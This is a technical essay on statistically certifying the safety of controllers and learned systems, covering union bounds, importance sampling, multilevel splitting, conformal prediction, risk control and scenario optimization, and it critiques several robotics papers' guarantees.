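The union bound works only if the 20 versions existed before anyone saw the test results. If the engineers watch the failed flights and retrain the controller until those flights pass, the final version depends on the test set. A controller could memorise all 1,000 flights, pass every one, and crash on most others. The cleanest remedy is still to draw a new sample of flights after each change.

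When collecting fresh samples for each version is impractical, the tester can restrict what the engineers learn. Suppose they may submit up to ten versions, stopping at the first that has no failures in the same 1,000 flights, and they hear only "pass" or "fail" each time. They submit a fourth version only after hearing "fail" three times, so what they would submit at each turn doesn't depend on which flights are in the test. A union bound over the ten possible versions then limits the failure rate of the one that passes to 0.53%. If the engineers also heard the number of failures, each new version could depend on which of a thousand possible counts they heard, and the bound would have to cover an enormous number of possible versions.

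*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents that improve themselves. These agents repeatedly propose changes to their own prompts, code or tools, test them on a fixed benchmark, and keep the ones that score better. False improvements can get through because an agent picks the best of several candidates, makes many comparisons, and designs later candidates in response to earlier results on the same tasks. Standard corrections for multiple testing address the first two causes but assume the third is absent.

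Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate won, if any. In each round, it compares K candidates with the current system on the same tasks. It looks only at tasks where one of the two succeeds and the other fails, and asks how likely a fair coin would be to give the candidate that many wins. The threshold for this test comes from a union bound over every sequence of decisions the agent could have seen. If m candidates have won before round t, there are C(t−1, m)·K^m such sequences, and each comparison gets the error allowance

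δ / [ t(t+1) · (m+1)(m+2) · C(t−1, m) · K^(m+1) ]

With eight candidates per round and δ = 0.05, the allowance in round 10 after two wins is about two in a billion. Even a candidate that lost no tasks to the current system would have to beat it on about 30 tasks to be accepted. This strict threshold gives 95% confidence that every change accepted during the whole run is a real improvement on the distribution the tasks came from.

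Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-classification problem. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning program in each of 200 rounds, and they repeated the experiment 30 times. They measured the true effect of each accepted change on 50,000 examples that no method could use. With 2,000 test examples, accepting the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false improvements across the 30 runs, about a fifth of all accepted changes. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final systems gained 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for accepting the best-scoring candidate. Dividing the error allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false improvements, but gained only 2.35 points. One likely reason is that REUSE has a larger allowance in the early rounds, when big improvements are easiest to find.

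The experiment supports the claim that the method protects against false improvements, though it covers only one dataset. It also suggests that false improvements did little harm here, since the unprotected search achieved just as large a gain. They would matter more where each accepted change is itself a safety claim.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to count

Getting a limit of one in a million takes three million clean flights, which may be more than a tester can run. Rare-event simulation makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for this. These methods can estimate a small p very efficiently, but the estimate doesn't automatically come with an upper limit.

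Importance sampling extends the weighting of flight types to individual inputs. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q instead of the intended distribution D, and gives each input x the weight D(x)/q(x). The total weight of the failures divided by n then equals p on average, as long as q can produce every input on which the network might fail.

Suppose strong side gusts occur on one real flight in 1,000. A tester simulates 5,000 flights with strong gusts and 5,000 without. Fifty of the gusty flights fail and none of the others do. Each gusty flight has a weight of 0.002, so the estimate of p is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 flights would probably have contained no failures.

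The upper limit on p is much weaker. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to the weighted total, but the tester can apply it to each group separately, with half of δ for each. The gusty flights then contribute at most 0.0013% to p. The others make up nearly all real flights, and 5,000 trials without a failure only limit their failure rate to 0.074%. The combined limit is 0.075%, which is worse than the 0.03% that 10,000 ordinary flights without a failure would have given. To improve it much, the tester would need far more flights without gusts or a proof that the controller can't fail on them.

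Importance sampling also works poorly when an input has many dimensions, as Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, point out. They adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which dates from the 1950s, to neural networks. It needs a score that shows how near each input comes to failure, such as the drone's smallest distance to an obstacle. For the drone it would work like this:

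1. Draw 10,000 flights from D and keep the 1,000 that came closest to an obstacle. Suppose these all came within 6 metres.
2. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Change the conditions of each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the flight back beyond 6 metres. The steps follow a rule that keeps likely conditions more common than unlikely ones.
4. Keep the closest tenth again, which might now be within 4 metres, and repeat until the cut-off reaches 1 metre.
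5. Multiply the fractions that survived. Five rounds of one tenth and a last round of 40% would give an estimated p of four in a million.

Webb and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had proved which of 500 safety properties the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 of these, while ordinary sampling missed the eight rarest even with ten billion samples. A typical run took about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. The time saved depends on how rare the failures are, because the researchers' settings required about 10 million network evaluations per round. For a limit of one in a million, three million ordinary samples would take less computation.

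Any failure that splitting finds is real, but the estimate of p is unbiased only if the random steps produce perfect samples at every level, and a finite number of steps can't guarantee that. Webb and colleagues repeated their runs 30 times and got very similar answers, which matched ordinary sampling wherever that was feasible. This is good evidence that the method worked on their networks, but it doesn't bound p with a stated confidence. An estimate of zero doesn't either. If the drone's sensor occasionally freezes and the drone flies straight into a wall, the flights most similar to that crash may all have wide clearances. The search would then discard them in its first round and might never find the failure.

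## Calibrating a safety margin with conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses the drone's 1,000 recorded distances to calculate a clearance that the drone will keep on nearly every flight. A count of failures ignores those distances. The method is called "split" because the tester keeps some samples out of training and calculates the clearance from those alone.

### From 1,000 distances to one promise

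The samples set aside form the calibration set. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a score, a number that is larger the nearer a sample comes to failure. For the drone, the score can be the smallest distance with a minus sign, so a clearance of 1.05 metres scores −1.05 and one of 12 metres scores −12.
2. Choose α, the share of new samples that may fall outside the region.
3. Draw n fresh samples and compute the score of each.
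4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
5. Form the region, which contains every outcome whose score is no larger than the threshold.

For 99% coverage from 1,000 flights, the rank is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, which rounds up to 991. The 991st smallest score corresponds to the tenth smallest distance. Suppose the ten smallest distances are 1.05, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6 metres. The tester then promises, with 99% coverage, that a new flight will stay at least 2.6 metres from every obstacle.

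The same steps work for different kinds of output. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) begins with an image classifier. The score is one minus the probability the network gives the correct label, and the region is a set of labels. The set is small when the network is confident and larger when several labels seem plausible.

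The method returns a region or a threshold, not an estimate of the failure probability p. A guaranteed clearance of 2.6 metres is compatible with a p of 0.1% or zero. If the tenth smallest distance were 0.8 metres, that would not prove that p is above 1%.

### Why the promise holds

The proof uses only the ranks of the flights' distances. If the new flight and the 1,000 calibration flights are exchangeable and no two distances are equal, the new flight's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. The promise fails only if the new flight comes closer to an obstacle than the tenth smallest calibration distance. At most nine calibration flights then came closer still, so the new flight is among the ten closest of the 1,001. The chance of this is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

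In general, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

Pr[ new score ≤ k-th smallest calibration score ] = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1), so the coverage for the drone lies between 99% and 99.1%. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The argument does not depend on the controller, the simulator or the shape of the distribution of distances.

It is easy to use n by mistake instead of n+1. The ordinary 99th percentile of 1,000 scores is the 990th, which would cover a new flight only 98.9% of the time. Lindemann and colleagues get the right rank by adding a score of infinity to the list before taking the percentile. The added score represents the new flight, as if it had gone as badly as possible.

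### What a single calibration set delivers

The 99% is marginal coverage, an average over both calibration sets and new flights. In practice, a tester calibrates once and relies on the result for every later flight, so the relevant coverage is the one achieved with the calibration set actually drawn. This is called training-conditional coverage, or calibration-conditional coverage in some recent work, including *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026).

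If 1,000 laboratories each simulate their own 1,000 flights and promise that flights will stay at least as far from obstacles as the tenth smallest distance in their simulations, some will promise too large a distance and others too small. We can compare their promises by replacing each distance with the share of all possible flights that come closer to an obstacle. If distances vary continuously, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the distances. The share of flights that come closer than a laboratory promised therefore behaves like the tenth smallest of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1.

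The coverage therefore has a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For the drone this is Beta(991, 10), which has a mean of 99.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. In about 46% of the laboratories, the true coverage is below 99%. Most of these are only slightly below, but in one laboratory in 20, more than 1.57% of flights are not covered. Over 10,000 later flights, such a laboratory should expect more than 157 uncovered flights instead of about 100.

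Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to choose a threshold that holds for one calibration set with a stated confidence. Suppose that at most a share ε of flights may break the promise, and let t be the distance that exactly this share of flights fails to keep. If the tester promises the j-th smallest distance, the promise is too generous only if that distance is greater than t. This happens only when fewer than j calibration flights came closer than t. Each flight does so with probability ε, so the chance of a false promise is

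Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to j−1

With 1,000 flights and ε = 1%, the sum is 0.457 for the tenth smallest distance and 0.029 for the fifth. A tester who promises the fifth smallest distance, 1.9 metres, therefore has 99% coverage with about 97% confidence. This is the same as running the ordinary method with α = 0.5% instead of 1%. The sixth smallest distance gives only 93% confidence.

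| Promised distance | Flights that break the promise, on average | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Chance that coverage is below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (1.05 m) | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.004% |
| 5th smallest (1.9 m) | 0.50% | 0.91% | 2.9% |
| 10th smallest (2.6 m) | 1.00% | 1.57% | 46% |

The tester has to pick a row before seeing the distances because, as Dietrich and colleagues stress, α must not depend on the data.

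The first row can cause confusion because the smallest of the 1,000 distances supports two different statements. A new flight comes closer than 1.05 metres with probability 1/1,001, averaged over calibration sets. With 95% confidence, the probability for this calibration set is at most 0.30%. Both figures come from the same flights. The first is about a third of the second because it is an average, and the true probability is above 1/1,001 in about 37% of calibration draws. The tester gets the same 0.30% limit on p by counting no failures in 1,000 flights, so "99.9% coverage" does not indicate a stronger method than "p at most 0.30%".

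Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this confusion could harm patients. The marginal guarantee effectively assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, but a hospital will probably calibrate once, perhaps on few images. They trained a network to recognise nine tissue types in colon images, then calibrated it for 90% coverage many times on separate sets. With ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations covered less than 85% of new images, close to the 19.7% (0.85^10) that the Beta distribution predicts. With 200 images per set, the shortfall disappeared.

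Kladny and colleagues add that training-conditional guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic if the tester will accept a more cautious threshold. With 29 calibration images, using the largest score as the threshold gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. Average coverage then rises to 96.7%, so the prediction sets contain more labels than 90% coverage requires.

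Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration samples are enough for most purposes. They base this on a 90% coverage target, for which actual coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With a 99% target, the true miss rate varies more relative to its 1% target, falling between 0.54% and 1.57% for nine out of ten calibration sets of 1,000 samples.

They also recommend a check for programming errors. The tester randomly splits the available scores into a calibration half and a test half, measures the coverage, and repeats this many times. The average should be very close to the target, though a single measurement can be further off. If the tester calibrates on 1,000 flights and tests on 1,000 new ones, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, so a result of 98.6% does not point to a mistake in the code.

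### When there are too few calibration samples

With 50 flights and a 99% target, the formula calls for the 51st smallest of 50 scores, which doesn't exist, so the only valid threshold is infinity. The guarantee then holds but gives no information about the drone's distance. A program that instead returns the largest of the 50 scores reports 99% coverage but gives 98.0% marginal coverage.

The threshold is finite only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which means at least 99 flights for 99% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. These minimums apply only to marginal coverage. With 99 flights, the tester has to promise the smallest distance observed, and the true coverage falls below 99% in 37% of calibration draws. For 95% confidence in 99% coverage, the tester needs 299 flights, the same number that a test with no failures would need.

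Vovk also gives a simpler formula for the adjustment, based on Hoeffding's inequality. The tester subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from ε and uses the result as α. Like Hoeffding's bound on p, this formula requires many more flights than necessary when failures are rare. With a 1% tolerance and 95% confidence, it gives no threshold until there are about 15,000 flights, whereas the binomial sum needs only 299.

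### Choosing a score

So far the lower bound on the drone's clearance has been the same for every flight, but a better score lets it vary with the conditions. Suppose a fast model forecasts the clearance from the wind and the layout of the obstacles. The tester defines the score as the forecast minus the actual clearance, so a large score means the forecast was much too high. If the tenth largest score is 1.8 metres, the tester subtracts 1.8 metres from every new forecast. A forecast of 9 metres gives a lower bound of 7.2 metres, and a forecast of 3 metres gives a lower bound of 1.2 metres.

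*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for simulated vehicles and other machines. The method trains a simple model to predict how far a run will be from violating its requirement, then uses conformal prediction to put an interval around the prediction. The verdict is safe if the interval is entirely above zero, unsafe if it is entirely below, and unknown if it contains zero. When the verdict is unknown, the method divides the range of conditions into smaller parts and trains a new model on each. A drone forecast of 2.5 metres would also be undecided under the 1-metre rule, because only 0.7 metres is guaranteed.

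A poor forecast does not break the coverage guarantee, but it can make the result useless. If the model ignores the wind and the tenth largest overestimate is 9 metres, most of the promised distances will be negative. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of an image classifier whose scores are random noise. The region is then a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the correct one as often as required. A tester should therefore report the size of the regions as well as the coverage.

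The forecasting model must not be trained on the calibration flights. If it is, its errors on them will be unusually small, and a new flight will no longer be exchangeable with them. The 99% is also an average over all flights, so a single overall threshold does not prevent the model's worst errors from all occurring in warehouses.

### Controlling other kinds of loss

A conformal region either contains the outcome or misses it, but many errors come in degrees. Suppose the drone's camera system marks possible obstacles, and a setting λ controls how readily it marks them. On a recorded flight, the loss might be the share of real obstacles that the system failed to mark. Raising λ makes the system mark more objects, so it can never increase the loss, although it may produce more false alarms.

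Conformal risk control chooses λ to limit the average loss. If no loss exceeds B, the method takes the smallest λ at which

average calibration loss ≤ α − (B−α)/n

With 1,000 calibration flights, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit α of 5%, the system may miss at most 4.905% of the obstacles per flight on average. This threshold is slightly below 5% because the method assumes the new flight has the worst possible loss. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the expected loss on a new sample is then at most α. Like marginal coverage, this guarantee is an average over calibration sets. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

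Risk-controlling prediction sets also account for the luck of the calibration draw: with probability at least 1−δ over that draw, the chosen setting has an expected loss of at most ε. The tester computes an upper limit on the expected loss at each λ, then chooses the smallest λ for which this limit and the limits at all larger settings are at most ε. The tester doesn't need to correct for trying many settings, because the loss only falls as λ rises. The method can choose too low a setting only if the limit is wrong at the point where the true loss crosses ε, which happens with probability at most δ. To support a 5% limit with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, the camera system can miss an average of at most 1.1% of obstacles in the 1,000 calibration flights, though a method that gives tighter upper limits would allow more misses.

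Other settings do not have such a consistent effect. A lower speed limit gives the drone more time to turn but also gives gusts more time to push it off course, so the safest speed may lie somewhere in the middle. For such cases, Learn then Test tests, for each setting, the hypothesis that the expected loss is above ε. It corrects for the number of tests and keeps only the settings for which it rejects the hypothesis. With probability at least 1−δ, every setting it keeps has an expected loss of at most ε, so the engineers can choose any of them.

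Suppose there are 20 speed limits, 1,000 flights at each, and a requirement that p be at most 1%. If a δ of 5% is divided equally among the 20 tests, a speed limit passes only if it has at most one failure. If the engineers have a good idea which speeds are safest, they can use fixed-sequence testing. They choose an order before seeing the results and test each speed at the full 5%, stopping at the first that does not pass. Each speed can then pass with up to four failures, but a badly chosen first speed can end the procedure before it accepts anything. Learn then Test can also enforce several requirements at once, such as at most 1% failures and at most 10% aborted flights, by accepting only settings that pass a test for each.

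Kladny and colleagues say that their criticism of marginal coverage does not generally apply to risk-controlling prediction sets or Learn then Test. But all three methods still limit an average over samples. An average miss rate of 5% could mean that the camera system misses one obstacle in 20 on every flight, or that it misses every obstacle on one flight in 20. If the second case is much worse, the loss has to penalize it more heavily.

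### Conformal margins in safety filters

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. It lets a command through if the command appears safe and changes it otherwise. Conformal prediction can supply the margin for error in that decision.

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) describes a filter for a simulated car following another. How hard the car in front will brake is unknown, so the filter uses a conformal bound on the braking, computed from 10,000 samples. It limits the following car's acceleration so that a condition on the gap and the speeds would still hold if the other car braked that hard. The target was at least an 80% probability that a car in a safe state stays safe for the next ten time steps, with 85% confidence over calibration sets. This requires that at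 most 2.2% of braking values exceed the bound at each step, because 0.978^10 is about 0.80.

Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, each with its own calibration set and 1,000 time steps, to compare a filter that corrects for the calibration set with one that uses the ordinary marginal threshold. A filter had to meet the 80% target in at least 85% of trials. The corrected filter met it in 99.97% of trials and the marginal filter in 52.23%. We expect a marginal result near one half from the Beta distribution, since marginal calibration lands above or below its target about equally often.

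The correction made the filter only slightly more cautious. It raised the average braking bound from 1.56 to 2.10 metres per second squared and lowered the permitted acceleration by the same 0.54. Planning for the hardest possible braking, 8 metres per second squared, would have lowered the permitted acceleration by a further 5.90. The corrected filter is still more cautious than necessary, because Lee and colleagues used the Hoeffding adjustment. By my calculation from their settings, this adjustment reduces α from 2.2% to about 0.8%, whereas the binomial sum would require reducing it only to about 1.9%.

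The simulation is much simpler than real driving. It draws the front car's acceleration independently every hundredth of a second, while a real driver may brake for several seconds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover accelerations that depend on earlier ones. Ten steps also last only a tenth of a second, so the experiment is weak evidence about the safety of cruise control, though it is good evidence about the two ways of calibrating.

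Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, studied when to take control away from a driving program. In their simulation, a car has to overtake another while a third approaches from the opposite direction. The main controller drives forward without avoiding either. They trained five networks, each together with its own evasive policy. Each network predicts how far from failure the car would stay if its policy took over. For each network, they compared predictions with simulated outcomes from 10,000 states and used the overestimates as scores. The filter subtracts the margin calculated from these scores from each new prediction and leaves the main controller in control only while the result is positive.

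The combined filter, or ensemble, steps in when all five networks give a result of zero or less, and follows the evasive policy of the most optimistic one. With α at 6%, Tabbara and colleagues ran each version 50 times:

| Version | Runs with a collision or a departure from the road |
|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 46% |
| Worst single network | 22% |
| Best single network | 2% |
| Ensemble | 4% |

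The filters clearly helped, but the ensemble and the best network differed by only one run. Two failures in 50 runs give a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the failure rate. The experiment suggests that an ensemble protects against relying on one bad network, but it doesn't suggest that an ensemble outperforms a good network.

The worst network also had the largest conformal margin, and lowering α did not steadily reduce the failures. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of runs and partly to the filter's effect on the car's path. A larger margin makes the evasive policy take over earlier, in situations that were rare in its training. The calibration states came from runs with a different switching rule, so they are not exchangeable with the states the car reaches under the new margin.

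Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they freeze the finished filter, draw new starting states and run it from each one to the end. They present the resulting certificate as conformal, although its α depends on the number of failures observed. The certificate is still valid, because its numbers match a Clopper–Pearson bound computed from the number of failures in these fresh runs.

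## Choosing between conformal prediction, scenario optimization and counting

Tabbara and colleagues put an observed number of failures into a conformal formula and got a valid limit on the failure rate. Other papers on robot safety do much the same, but Coppola and Mazo argue that the practice is unsound. Scenario optimization is also part of the dispute, and it often produces the same number as conformal prediction and counting from the same flights.

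### Fitting a region and certifying it with the same flights

Scenario optimization solves an optimization problem with sampled constraints and bounds the probability that the solution violates a newly sampled constraint. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on building prediction regions, traces the approach to Calafiore and Campi (2006).

Suppose the tester wants to promise a clearance that shrinks as the wind rises, given by a − b·w for a wind speed w. Each simulated flight, with wind w_i and smallest distance d_i, supplies one constraint:

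maximise a − 5b, subject to a − b·w_i ≤ d_i for every flight i

The program finds the line that is highest at a typical wind of 5 metres per second while staying at or below all 1,000 recorded distances. A new flight violates this bound if it comes closer to an obstacle than the distance the line gives for that flight's wind speed.

The line usually rests on only two flights, and deleting any of the others would leave it where it is. This is why the guarantee depends on the number of variables. With m variables and n independent flights, at most a share ε of new flights violate the promise, with confidence 1−δ, if

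Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(n−i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to m−1

This is the binomial tail used for counting, with m−1 in place of the number of failures. For two variables, 1,000 flights and 95% confidence, ε is 0.47%, the same as the limit on p after one failure. For eleven variables, ε is 1.69%, the same as the limit after ten failures.

The constraints must also be convex, meaning that if two choices of the variables satisfy a constraint, any weighted average of them does too. The constraints for fitting a line are convex, but those for training a neural network's weights generally aren't. A network also usually has far more weights than the tester has flights, and then the sum equals 1 and the formula gives no limit below 100%. So this theorem can be used to certify a line or an ellipsoid fitted around a network's behaviour, but not the training of the network itself.

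One awkward flight can drag the whole line down. In 2011 Campi and Garatti published a version that lets the tester drop k flights, as long as dropping them improves the solution. Dietrich and colleagues give its condition as

C(k+m−1, k) · Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(n−i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to k+m−1

The tester calculates k from n, ε and δ beforehand but may choose which flights to drop after seeing them. The factor in front of the sum accounts for this later choice. Dropping five flights raises the limit for the two-variable line from 0.47% to 1.48%.

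With one variable, the program finds the smallest c such that s_i ≤ c for every remaining flight, where a flight's score s_i is the negative of its smallest distance. If the tester drops the k largest scores, c is the next largest. The factor in front of the sum is now 1, so the condition is the plain binomial tail up to k. For the drone, dropping the four closest flights gives a promised minimum distance of 1.9 metres, the fifth smallest distance, and the chance that more than 1% of new flights come closer than that is 2.9%.

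Conformal prediction gave the same distance and the same 2.9%. This agrees with *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, which describes conformal prediction as a scenario program whose only variable is the threshold. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) explores how results from each field might be used in the other.

### Two papers that used conformal prediction to certify safety

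Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, start with a network that estimates, for each starting state, how far the system will stay from failure. The states with estimates above a chosen level form a supposedly safe set. To check this set, they draw N states from it, simulate the system from each and count the number of failures, k.

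They then derive a limit on the unsafe share of the set, first from scenario optimization and then from conformal prediction, and get the same inequality. In their main example, three cars must avoid each other. An earlier method could certify only sets in which no sampled run failed. Allowing some failures increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 but lowered the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%.

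*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats a robot simulator as a random number generator that produces a cost for each run. It bounds the average cost, the quantiles of the cost and the probability of failure. It obtains the failure bound by inverting the binomial tail directly, and notes after the proof that conformal prediction applied to pass/fail results reduces to the Clopper–Pearson bound.

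Coppola and Mazo reject both that remark and Lin and Bansal's conformal derivation. They say that conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a predicted set, while a safety certificate needs a bound on p.

### The two-sample example

Coppola and Mazo illustrate this with a calibration set of two runs. A run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes, and α is at least 2/3 but less than 1. If at least one run passes, the conformal region contains only the score 0, which means the prediction is that the next run will pass. If both fail, the region contains both scores, so it rules out neither outcome.

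For any tolerance ε, Vovk's formula guarantees with confidence ε² that the region covers at least a share 1−ε of new runs. With ε = 50%, the confidence is 25%. If the true failure probability p is 60%, both runs fail 36% of the time, and the region then covers every new run. The other 64% of the time, the region contains only passes, so it covers only 40% of new runs.

The guarantee is true, because coverage reaches 50% in 36% of cases and the formula requires only 25%. But it holds only because of the cases in which the region predicts nothing. Whenever the region predicts a pass, the conclusion that p is at most 50% is false. Coppola and Mazo conclude that nothing about p follows from the guarantee and recommend binomial confidence intervals instead.

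They also object that the tester must choose α and ε before seeing the data. Lin and Bansal set α = (k+1)/(N+1), where k is the number of failures they observed.

### Does the example rule out a safety test?

The example does show that the result can't be read as giving a tester who sees the region predict a pass 25% confidence in the fixed statement "p is at most 50%", because that statement is true or false whatever the sample.

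In a test, by contrast, the tester might decide beforehand to claim that p is at most 50% if the region predicts a pass, and to claim nothing otherwise. If p is 60%, this procedure makes a false claim 64% of the time, while a confidence of 25% permits false claims up to 75% of the time. For any p above ε, the chance of a false claim is 1−p², which is less than 1−ε². Making no claim when both runs fail does not artificially inflate the confidence, since no test makes a claim when the system does not pass.

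Clopper–Pearson limits behave the same way. Of the 1,000 laboratories, any that see no failures report a false limit, and the confidence comes from how rarely that happens. So the two-sample example does not show a difference between conformal prediction and the binomial methods that Coppola and Mazo prefer.

In practice, a tester might accept the drone if at most 4 of 1,000 flights fail. If p is at most 1%, accepting is correct. If p is above 1%, the chance of four or fewer failures is below 2.9%, by the same sum used for the fifth smallest distance. If the tester fixes the rule in advance, it is therefore a valid test of whether p is at most 1%, with 97% confidence.

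The conformal version sets α at 0.5%, uses the fifth smallest distance as its lower bound, and accepts the drone if that bound is at least 1 metre. The fifth smallest distance is at least 1 metre exactly when no more than four flights fail, so both versions accept the same drones. Vincent and colleagues note this equivalence for their own quantile and failure bounds. They also prove that if a system is accepted only when its upper limit is below the requirement, the probability of false acceptance is at most δ.

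### When α depends on the data

The objection to Lin and Bansal's α is correct. Vovk's result applies to a rank chosen in advance, such as the fifth smallest distance. It doesn't apply if the tester counts the failures first and then picks the rank just beyond them, because that rank varies with the sample. Lin and Bansal also give the safe share of their set a Beta distribution, but the safe share of a fixed set is a constant. The Beta distribution describes the coverage of a threshold at a fixed rank, which varies with the sample. Their scenario derivation has a similar gap, since it discards however many runs failed, while the theorem assumes a fixed number k of discarded runs.

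The paper's final inequality is nevertheless the binomial tail up to k, and the smallest ε that satisfies it is the Clopper–Pearson bound. In one case, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, and the paper reported that at least 99.979% of the set was safe, at 90% confidence. Clopper–Pearson gives the same figure. For a set fixed before sampling, the reported number is therefore right even though the derivation is flawed. An engineer who relied on it doesn't need to repeat the simulations, though the report should cite the binomial argument.

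Vincent and colleagues' failure bound is unaffected, because their proof doesn't use conformal prediction. Their remark is also defensible, because a single conformal predictor with a fixed α gives only one test, for one value of ε. But a tester can set up such a test for every ε in advance, each with the same δ, and report the smallest ε whose test the system passes, which is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

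### What a conformal repair costs

Dietrich and colleagues agree that Lin and Bansal chose α incorrectly, and they repair the conformal argument with a union bound. With 1,000 flights, the number of failures can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so before seeing the count they prepare a separate conformal statement for each of the 1,001 possibilities and give each an equal share of the error, δ/1,001.

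This makes the limit much weaker. For the drone at 95% confidence:

| Failures in 1,000 flights | Counting | Conformal prediction with the union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 0.91% | 1.85% |

With four failures, the corrected limit no longer supports the claim that p is at most 1%, although the fixed test does.

The correction is valid but unnecessary. A union bound allows for each of the 1,001 statements being wrong in a different set of samples. Here, a limit falls below p only if the number of failures is below a certain cut-off. That single event has probability at most δ, so the counting argument doesn't need to divide δ. The extra 0.69 percentage points after a clean test therefore come from the method of proof and add no protection.

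Dietrich and colleagues measured the difference on a Duffing oscillator, a simple system that can behave chaotically. They fitted an ellipsoid around its reachable set, the states the system may be in after a given time, and set an upper limit on the probability that a new run would end outside the ellipsoid. With a δ of one in a billion and 1,500 fresh samples, the average limit over 50 trials was 0.0226 for counting and 0.0280 for the corrected conformal method. With 15,000 samples, the limits were 0.0073 and 0.0084.

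These gaps are much smaller than the drone's threefold difference, mainly because δ was already so small. The calculation already allows for a factor of a billion, so a further factor of 1,501 matters less. The correction would make a larger relative difference at ordinary confidence levels.

### Conformal prediction against scenario optimization

Dietrich and colleagues also prove that conformal prediction and one-variable scenario optimization return the same region if they use the same samples and keep the same number of scores. They try to meet this condition by setting the conformal α equal to the scenario ε, but report that the resulting equations are numerically unstable. This is unsurprising because when α equals ε, the conformal threshold usually has only about a 50% chance of reaching its target, whereas the scenario program is meant to reach it with high confidence. For the drone,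 the two methods match when α is 0.5% and ε is 1%.

This affects how we should read Dietrich and colleagues' other experiment, which used 1,047 samples, with α and ε both at 5% and δ at one in a billion. The scenario program dropped six samples and reduced the ellipsoid's volume by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2. They conclude that conformal prediction needs more data to give a PAC guarantee.

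But the two runs were set up to give different guarantees. The scenario program had to cover at least 95% of new runs, while the conformal run only had to stay within five percentage points of 95%, so its region could be smaller. With α at about 0.67%, conformal prediction would also have excluded six samples and returned the same region with the same guarantee. When Dietrich and colleagues used 72,347 samples and a margin of half a percentage point, the regions were nearly identical.

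Their practical advice mostly still holds after this correction. They recommend counting for a tight limit on a finished region, and scenario optimization when the tester wants to fit the region and certify it with the same samples. They see conformal prediction as a way to adjust a region that fits badly. A one-variable scenario program makes the same adjustment, so a tester who already knows one of these methods has little reason to switch.

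### Choosing the set after seeing the failures

So far the set has been fixed before sampling. Lin and Bansal instead calculate the limit for sets at many levels and suggest that engineers use the results to find a set that is safe enough. For the drone, this would be like trying several maximum wind speeds and choosing the highest at which the drone passes.

This raises the same problem as picking the best of 20 controllers. If p is just above 1% under each of 20 wind limits, and the tester runs 1,000 separate flights for each, there is a 44% chance that at least one limit passes the four-failure test. Reusing the same flights for several limits would make their results more alike and reduce this chance, but it would not remove the problem.

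Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 20 plans for a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg-shaped object of uncertain weight and friction. In each of 500 repetitions, they picked the plan with the lowest upper limit on a cost quantile. The limit was too low more often than δ allows unless they corrected for choosing among 20 plans, in which case the limit met its stated confidence.

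The choice probably matters very little in Lin and Bansal's experiments. They usually set δ to 10⁻¹⁶, so even if they had compared 1,000 levels listed in advance, the total chance of a false limit would be at most 10⁻¹³. The choice matters more for a tester working at 95% confidence, where δ is 0.05.

That tester can divide δ, use fixed-sequence testing from the lightest wind upwards, or count failures in a new set of flights, as with controllers and speed limits. Engineers may also use the simulations to improve the network. Lin and Bansal retrained a network on simulated outcomes for a rocket landing among no-go zones, and the volume they could certify as 99.99% safe rose from 0 to 0.19. Such a gain is real only if engineers certify the new set with samples they did not use for training.

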